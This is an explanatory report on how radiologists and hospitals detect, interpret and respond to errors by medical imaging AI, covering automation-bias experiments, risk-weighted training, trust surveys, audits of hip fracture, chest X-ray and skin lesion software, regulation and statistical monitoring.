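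The results for false positives conflict. The chest radiologists made more errors when the supposed AI was wrong, while the mammography readers made fewer. This may be because the chest radiologists saw the word "Abnormal" and heard the experimenter read it aloud, whereas the mammography product gave each mark a score. On one healthy mammogram, its marks scored only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something there without AI, but only two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

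Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, so the radiologists had good reason to rely on it by the time it failed.

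### Good explanations of wrong answers

Comparing types of error across studies is difficult because so much else differs. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, came closer to a direct test. They gave 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, which was right 70% of the time. Depending on the condition, the suggestion came with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, which produced four combinations:

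| | Higher-rated explanation | Lower-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **Wrong advice** | Misleading | Revealing |

The "misleading" cases resemble justified errors presented with their justification, because the diagnosis is wrong but much of the supporting description fits the film. In these cases, participants who saw a written explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than those who saw none. In one "revealing" case, a poor explanation helped participants notice that the suggestion was wrong.

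This supports the worry about plausible errors, but the radiologists rated whether an explanation was true of the film, not whether it described how the model had reached its answer. A model that responded to a drain could still produce an accurate sentence about a faint shadow. The participants also liked written explanations best. They judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made all the models equally accurate.

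AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which heat maps did better. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, and then with ratings and heat maps, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category of suspicion, which made them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the rating before making their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

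The halving is surprising because Jabbour and colleagues had found only a small and uncertain benefit from heat maps. The order of the sessions may explain part of it, since the heat maps always came last, after two rounds of practice. If the maps came from the unaltered model, they would also sometimes have contradicted the altered rating, making the error easier to notice than a real one. The study shows that radiologists follow plausible errors, but it can't show whether they follow them more often than obvious ones, because it included no obviously wrong ratings.

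### Training a model to avoid fatal errors

Developers could also try to change which errors a model makes. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates propose a method called Risk-Calibrated Learning, which penalises some wrong diagnoses more heavily than others during training. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. Their version multiplies this by a penalty M that depends on the true diagnosis y and the model's current answer ŷ:

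loss = M(y, ŷ) × −ln(p)

The loss is multiplied by M, which is 1 for a correct answer or a mix-up between two benign or two malignant diagnoses, 5 for a benign lesion called malignant, and 20 for a malignant lesion called benign. If the model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.2, the loss before multiplication is about 1.6. It stays at 1.6 if the model confuses two kinds of harmless mole, but rises to 8 if it calls a mole melanoma and 32 if it calls a melanoma a mole.

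They compared this with focal loss, a common method that concentrates training on hard examples, on four image collections and two types of network. On brain scans, both methods missed almost no tumours. The other results were mixed:

| Images and network | Malignant cases called benign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 39.4% → 18.2% | 80.9% → 76.1% |
| Skin lesions, vision transformer | 43.3% → 24.1% | 76.3% → 69.0% |
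| Prostate slides, ResNet-50 | 9.1% → 6.2% | 63.6% → 69.3% |
| Prostate slides, vision transformer | 10.7% → 0.8% | 71.1% → 57.8% |
| Breast slides, ResNet-50 | 3.0% → 2.4% | 53.8% → 56.0% |
| Breast slides, vision transformer | 0.9% → 0.6% | 54.8% → 47.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a 92.4% reduction in fatal errors, comes from the prostate transformer, which also lost 13 points of accuracy. The result for skin lesions with ResNet-50 seems more useful. Missed malignant lesions fell from 121 to 56, and false alarms rose from 176 to 252, or about 1.2 extra false alarms for each extra malignant lesion found. The published error counts total 410 before and 417 after, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of almost five points in accuracy. More extreme penalties do not help. With a penalty of 20 for missed malignancy and none for false alarms, the model missed only 3.6% of malignant lesions,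 but apparently by calling most lesions malignant.

This is a reasonable way to make a model more cautious. But the paper uses "visual ambiguity" only for mistakes within a group, which it treats as safe. In practice, images are often ambiguous between benign and malignant. Dermatopathologists split evenly over whether some slides showed a cancer or a wart, and the second readers in the breast screening study let most of the false alarms on benign masses stand. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates write that the method works by "pushing ambiguous samples into the 'safe' zone", which implies that many of the errors it prevents involved ambiguous images.

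Mistakes within a group are not always safe. The prostate collection puts three grades of cancer in one group, so calling the most aggressive grade the least aggressive carries no extra penalty. Confusing a glioma with a meningioma on the brain scans also carries no extra penalty, although these tumours usually need different treatment. The paper acknowledges that a fixed two-group scheme may be too simple for diseases on which experts often disagree. A lower rate of fatal errors also doesn't show that the remaining ones are easier to excuse.

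### Trust after false alarms in live use

In ordinary work, clinicians form their opinion of a product over months. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who had used a commercial product to detect bleeding in the skull while reading scans for a national remote service.

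| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I scrutinise a scan less if the AI calls it negative | 6.2% |
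| I would recommend continued use | 29.2% |

Some of this dissatisfaction would arise even with a good product. If 2% of scans show a bleed and the software detects 90% of bleeds and clears 95% of healthy scans, then 1,000 scans produce 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, although it would be right on about 95% of scans.

The survey had no question on whether understandable false alarms damaged trust less than absurd ones. In their comments, radiologists attributed false alarms to calcium deposits, movement and streaks on the images. Deposits can resemble blood, so reviewers might well excuse some of those errors, but they still interrupted the radiologists' work. Neuroradiologists, who presumably recognise such mimics most easily, were more likely than the others to say the false alarms outweighed the benefits (52.2% against 23.8%). This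 suggests an understandable cause doesn't make specialists more tolerant of false alarms, although the groups were small.

The reason for a disagreement may affect trust, according to a smaller study of a different kind of software. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) watched 16 clinicians use a system that predicts risk from health records. When the system disagreed with a clinician but showed plausible evidence, the clinician did not necessarily trust it less, and sometimes thought again. The clinicians also became more confident with the system, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same.

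### Trust and reliance

That last result shows why trust, which is a feeling, should be distinguished from reliance, which is what clinicians do with the output. Reliance is appropriate when clinicians accept the model's answers where it is usually right and check or overrule them where it is often wrong. A survey measures trust, and people may not know how they behave. Only 6.2% of the radiologists in the haemorrhage survey said they scrutinised negative scans less, but the mammography readers missed many more of the cancers that their AI had missed. The products and tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

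Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss the philosopher Thi Nguyen's account of trust, in which trusting something means not questioning it, as a climber stops thinking about the rope. They argue that people who decide how to deploy or regulate AI are not entitled to that attitude. The experiments suggest that clinicians shouldn't adopt it either, even towards a product whose known errors all look reasonable.

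Such a product may also improve safety less than its accuracy suggests, because it tends to fail on the images that clinicians find hard. Suppose a clinician and a model each miss 10% of cancers, and the clinician accepts every cancer that the model finds. The pair still misses 10% if they miss the same cancers, but only 1% if their misses are unrelated. The real figure would be higher than 1% because some clinicians would follow the model's errors. If the clinician wrongly deferred to the model on 30% of the cancers that only the clinician would have found, the pair would miss 1% + 0.30 × 9%, or 3.7%, which is still far better than 10%. A model whose misses are less excusable could therefore be more useful, as long as clinicians keep looking for themselves and accept its correct findings, which the second readers and pathologists did not always do.

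The distinction is more useful for deciding when to rely on a model than for raising or lowering trust in general. If a model is known to make errors when patients have no drain, a clinician should give little weight to a negative result in such a patient, however clear the film looks. If the known errors occur on faint or blurred films, the clinician should be wary of both the model's reading and their own on those films, and another scan may be sensible.

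## What hospitals and makers do with labelled errors

After reviewers label an error, the hospital or the software's maker decides what to change, if anything. The decision depends partly on the label, but also on how often the error recurs, how much harm it does and who can fix its cause.

### Responses to each kind of error

| Label | Response | Who can do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | Add a second reader | Hospital | A dermatologist re-reads the lesions that the software calls benign |
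| Justified | Change the threshold | Maker, or hospital if the product allows it | The software misses fewer faint pneumothoraces but raises more false alarms |
| Justified | Abstain on poor images | Either | The software returns no answer on a blurred photograph |
| Justified | Accept the error | Hospital | Radiologists dismiss an occasional nipple shadow |
| Unjustified | Exclude the affected images | Either | Films of deformed hips go straight to a radiologist |
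| Unjustified | Retrain the model | Maker | The maker adds films of pneumothorax without a drain |
| Unjustified | Warn users | Either | Staff learn that a negative result means little in a patient without a drain |
| Unjustified | Report the error | Hospital to maker, and either to the regulator | The maker learns of a fault that other hospitals may share |
| Unjustified | Withdraw the software | Either | The hospital returns to its earlier way of working |

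An error's label is only a starting point for choosing a fix. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast screening product whose recall rate tripled after a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The women's breasts hadn't changed, so the extra false positives were presumably unjustified, but a new threshold was enough to bring the recall rate back to normal.

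Excluding some patients can also defeat the purpose of the software. A hospital could stop using the drain-dependent pneumothorax model on films without a drain, but those films come from the patients who most need a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues add that exclusion works only if staff can recognise the affected patients before the software analyses their images. They also warn that exclusion could create a two-tier service, with some groups receiving worse care.

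### Why users and makers have different options

The maker can retrain the model, give more weight to the cases it gets wrong, or rewrite the instructions for use, though a substantial change may need new regulatory approval. The hospital usually can't alter the model, but it controls which images the software receives and who checks the output.

Hospitals and makers can act on the same cue in different ways. If a model responds to the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, the maker can retrain it on X-rays with varied markers. The hospital can standardise where radiographers place the letters, which may solve the problem sooner.

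A hospital can find out what happened to its patients, and the maker can collect errors from many hospitals, so each has information the other lacks. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses because another hospital may not have the safeguard that prevented harm. They also recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the software. Without such a rule, the hospital has to weigh the harm of continued errors against the harm of sudden withdrawal while the problem is under way.

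### The hip fracture audit

The medical algorithmic audit is a procedure for reaching these decisions, and its worked example is the hip fracture detector. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, the developers trained the detector on more than 45,000 X-rays from one emergency department. It found 95.5% of fractures, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist in the comparison, and correctly cleared 99.5% of unbroken hips, compared with 97% for the doctors. The audit had five stages:

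1. **Scoping.** The auditors defined what the software was for and what it should improve. A positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, further imaging. The intended benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.
2. **Mapping.** They listed what could go wrong and scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Auditors can also score how easily staff would detect a failure, but here most failures would have been hard to detect, so that score wouldn't have separated them.
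3. **Collecting artefacts.** "Artefacts" here means documents and data. The auditors obtained the model, the validation and test images with their saliency maps, and records of development and earlier tests.
4. **Testing.** They read through the false positives and false negatives, looking for shared features and for surprising mistakes. Abnormal bones and joints appeared unusually often, so they labelled every such hip in the data, including those the model had got right. The model was wrong on half of them.
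5. **Reflection.** They decided that false positives on deformed hips needed further monitoring. If the monitoring confirmed a failure mode, the remedy might be to exclude such hips from the intended use.

In the last stage, Liu and colleagues reasonably treat subgroup results as tentative findings to confirm in a larger sample, because small groups can have extreme error rates by chance. If a group contained 10 hips and the model was wrong on 5, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

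The audit also found that the model had missed an extremely obvious fracture. That error is much harder to excuse than a mistake on a badly deformed hip, but the mistakes on deformed hips formed a pattern, which led to a possible change in how the model is used. A hospital can't tell from a single bizarre miss which patients to exclude, but it can report the miss so that the maker can look for similar cases.

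### ChestLink and films that nobody else reads

Oxipit's ChestLink reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist when its confidence is high. In an interview on Oxipit's website, Dr. Aditya Kale, the medical algorithmic audit lead at University Hospital Birmingham, describes a study of X-rays from 2018. About 140,000 were suitable for the software, and it reported just under 15,000 of them as normal, which would have removed about a tenth of the reporting work.

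Kale gives a discordance rate of 4%, which fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the films. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* appears to cover part of the same project in more detail. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 (4.3%) of the 9,821 films that the software classified as normal. The researchers judged 15 of the 426 clinically significant.

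These figures suggest that Kale's percentages are also shares of the films the software called normal. If so, 1% would be about 150 wrongly cleared films a year. The fall from 4% to 1% means that expert review ruled out about three-quarters of the apparent errors, although Kale doesn't say how many of those came from mistakes in the original reports.

The team concentrated on discordant films, so shared misses stay hidden. It was also modelling what would have happened to patients whose diagnosis the software missed. For software that works alone, this modelling is more useful than judging whether the miss was excusable, because no radiologist looks at the film afterwards and an absurd miss is as likely to go uncorrected as an understandable one.

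Kale recommended running the software in shadow mode, where it doesn't affect care, before any live use. Oxipit describes a similar stage in which its team and the hospital's analyse mismatches together.

### DERM and its root cause panel

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses dermatoscope images of suspicious skin lesions. If it classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient is eligible for discharge from the urgent cancer pathway. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) reports on the monitoring of DERM at two English hospital trusts from July 2021 to October 2022. A dermatologist reviewed every proposed discharge.

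| Trust and software version | Cancers that DERM labelled as cancer | Benign lesions cleared | Proposed discharges overturned | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 722 of 752 (96.0%) | 49.4% | 502 of 1,393 | 11 |
| West Suffolk, version A | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 40.7% | 81 of 168 | 1 |
| Birmingham, version B | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | 73.4% | 588 of 1,486 | 0 |
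| West Suffolk, version B | 68 of 68 (100%) | 70.1% | 146 of 297 | 0 |

Version B labelled the two remaining cancers as Bowen's disease, a very early form of skin cancer, so it still referred both patients. The maker's update, which a hospital couldn't have made itself, cleared many more benign lesions without an apparent loss of sensitivity.

When DERM missed a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed the images, the clinical details and the laboratory report. They chose among causes such as a lesion that DERM should not have assessed, another technical factor, an unusual presentation, or a problem with the AI's performance. The "unusual presentation" label is close to a justified error, but "AI performance" matches an unjustified error less closely because the panel could choose it without identifying a spurious cue. The researchers also recommend adversarial testing, which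 could reveal such a cue by having auditors change the input and see how the output responds.

Version A classified three rare cancers as benign. Two were deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin, and the reviewers judged these two unsuitable for the service. That judgement leads to better screening of referrals, whereas an "AI performance" label would have directed attention to the model.

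The researchers, who all had ties to the maker, concluded that the evidence supported removing the second read. A later hospital study casts doubt on this. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England, starting in November 2024. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions after DERM had proposed a diagnosis, and sent 80 of them to a clinic. Four that DERM had classified as benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. The software in effect abstained on another 208 lesions, which went to a dermatologist because their images were unsuitable for it.

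DERM's sensitivity in that study was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists' first diagnosis. Both figures come only from biopsied lesions, so they have the same verification bias as other selected samples. In the main comparison, DERM named the exact diagnosis in only 28.6% of biopsied lesions, against 61.6% for the dermatologists. Part of that gap is deliberate, because DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses its threshold even when a harmless one is more likely. Many of its false positives therefore result from the chosen threshold, and retraining may not be the right response to them.

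The maker has since published results from a much larger sample. The poster *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 116,419 lesions assessed between December 2023 and November 2025, of which 77.5% had a confirmed outcome. Sensitivity was 96.9% for melanoma, 98.1% for squamous cell carcinoma and 97.9% for basal cell carcinoma. These rates imply about 220 missed cancers out of 9,643, and the poster does not break down the causes.

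NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows NHS teledermatology services to use DERM while they gather more evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026) includes data on DERM's autonomous use, such as referral rates, workload and time to diagnosis. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends keeping the second read for patients with black or brown skin, because only 94 lesions from patients with the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis in early monitoring, and one of them was a basal cell carcinoma.

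### What the reviews cost

The published counts give a rough idea of how many expert readings it takes to find one important error:

| Review | Expert readings | Important errors found | Readings per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM version A, both trusts | 1,561 | 12 cancers | 130 |
| DERM version B, both trusts | 1,783 | None | – |
| DERM, Earnshaw and colleagues | 311 | 4 cancers | 78 |
| ChestLink, discordant films | 426 | 15 significant findings | 28 |

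ChestLink's figure appears to have taken little work to produce because clinicians had already reported all the films, so the consultant needed to review only the disagreements. A hospital that used the software to avoid those first readings would lose that advantage.

None of these reviews has a reported time per case. The Dutch radiologist spent about three seconds on each discordant film, but was looking for missed findings, and a root cause panel would need far longer. If DERM's four panel members each spent 15 minutes on a case, each error would take an hour of expert time, and the 220 or so recent failures would take about 220 hours. McLauchlan and colleagues report that a dermatologist gave every included lesion a second read. At one minute each, the 116,419 lesions would take about 1,940 hours. On these assumptions, finding the errors takes much more time than explaining them.

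### What guidance and regulation require

The Royal College of Radiologists asks British departments to monitor three things: how staff use the software, whether it fits into the workflow, and how accurate it is. Its recommendations include:

- auditing outputs against pathology or patient outcomes where possible, and otherwise against reports or follow-up imaging
- tracking how often the software and clinicians disagree, and whether it matters
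- comparing results across scanners and image-processing software
- watching for changes in the patients and in how common the disease is
- looking for patterns in the errors, such as one type of disease that the software keeps missing
- checking the effect on later care, such as follow-up scans and referrals

In one example, disagreement over pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% across two audits. The department then reviews the affected cases and monitors more closely until it understands the cause. This advice is about explaining a change in performance, so a department could follow it without explaining any individual error. A model that had relied on chest drains since installation might never trigger such a review. The College's sample audit for pneumothorax software doesn't record whether a film shows a drain, and it counts a case as correct when the software and the report agree.

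Reporting depends on harm. The College tells departments to report to the British regulator any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. An excusable miss that delayed treatment would qualify, but the marked pacemaker probably wouldn't.

British law requires departments to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the version in use. Makers have the legal duty to monitor their products after sale. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that the EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation also require monitoring after sale, and that the FDA's approach requires monitoring of real-world performance. They add that makers don't always do this monitoring.

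A duty to monitor is weaker than a duty to establish why an error occurred. According to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, British and American regulators required surveillance but didn't specify what data makers should collect, how they should analyse it or what audits they should do. Stogiannos and colleagues don't describe a duty to explain individual errors in the EU either. These accounts date from 2023 and 2025, so they can't show whether the EU or US rules in force in late 2026 go further. For clinical trials, Liu and colleagues note that two reporting guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, already make analysis of error cases a minimum requirement.

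### Monitoring with few labels

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates.

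Their procedure starts by testing whether the data have changed. A test for a change in the images or the patient mix needs no diagnoses, so a hospital can run it on every case. If it finds a change, the hospital collects reference diagnoses for a sample and tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. With M₀ as performance before deployment and M₁ as performance now, the two hypotheses are:

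H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Suppose accuracy was 90% in a test so large that its uncertainty is negligible, and the hospital tolerates a fall of 3 points. It then checks 400 recent cases and finds 83% accuracy, a fall of 7 points, which is 4 more than it tolerates. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/400), or 1.9 points, so the excess is 2.1 standard errors. This is above the usual one-sided cut-off of 1.64, so the hospital should act. With only 100 cases, the same 83% would be 1.1 standard errors beyond the limit, too little to rule out chance.

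If the test confirms a fall, the next step is to find the patients most affected and collect more diagnoses for them. But testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms and to choosing the most informative cases to label, but they call the shortage of reference diagnoses an open problem.

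All these tests detect change, so a model that has relied on chest drains from the start will pass them as long as drains remain equally common. Formal monitoring can show a hospital when to start looking for a cause, but it can't replace the initial search for spurious cues.

### Correcting selected errors after training

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates propose correcting some errors automatically without retraining the model. (Their Risk-Calibrated Learning, by contrast, changes the training itself.) They add two small models that see only the probabilities that the classifier gave to each diagnosis:

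1. The first predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If it predicts that the answer is right, nothing changes.
2. If it predicts an error, the second model predicts whether the error crosses the line between benign and malignant.
3. If so, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis on the other side of the line. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer.

For example, a classifier might give a lesion a 0.42 probability of being a harmless mole, a 0.30 probability of being melanoma and lower probabilities for everything else. Its original answer would be a mole, but if both added models flagged the case, the answer would change to melanoma.

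| Stored test set | Fall in errors between benign and malignant | Accuracy on benign against malignant, after correction | Flagged answers that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 34.1% | 90.4% | 66% |
| Prostate slides | 12.6% | 92.1% | 49% |

On the skin lesions, the correction reduced errors between benign and malignant by 34.1%, from 220 to about 145, and raised accuracy on the exact diagnosis from 79.2% to 83.5%. These gains are useful, and the correction took only 0.1 milliseconds per image. However, the 34.1% combines missed cancers with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many missed cancers the system recovered. A switch can also turn a correct diagnosis of cancer into a benign one. About a third of the answers flagged as wrong on skin lesions, and half of those on prostate slides, were right, although the system switched only those that the second model also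 flagged.

The added models learned from the classifier's outputs on its own training images. Liu and colleagues warn that errors on training images often have little relationship to errors after deployment, so the method needs testing in a hospital new to the classifier. The method is also poorly suited to confident errors caused by a spurious cue. If surgical ink makes a classifier confident that a harmless mole is a melanoma, its probabilities may look the same as those for a real melanoma, and the added models do not receive the image.

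A more cautious version would send flagged cases to a clinician without changing the diagnosis. On skin lesions, about two of every three flagged cases would contain a real error. That is a much higher share than in the second reads of DERM's proposed discharges, although many of the errors would be confusions between two benign or two malignant diagnoses.
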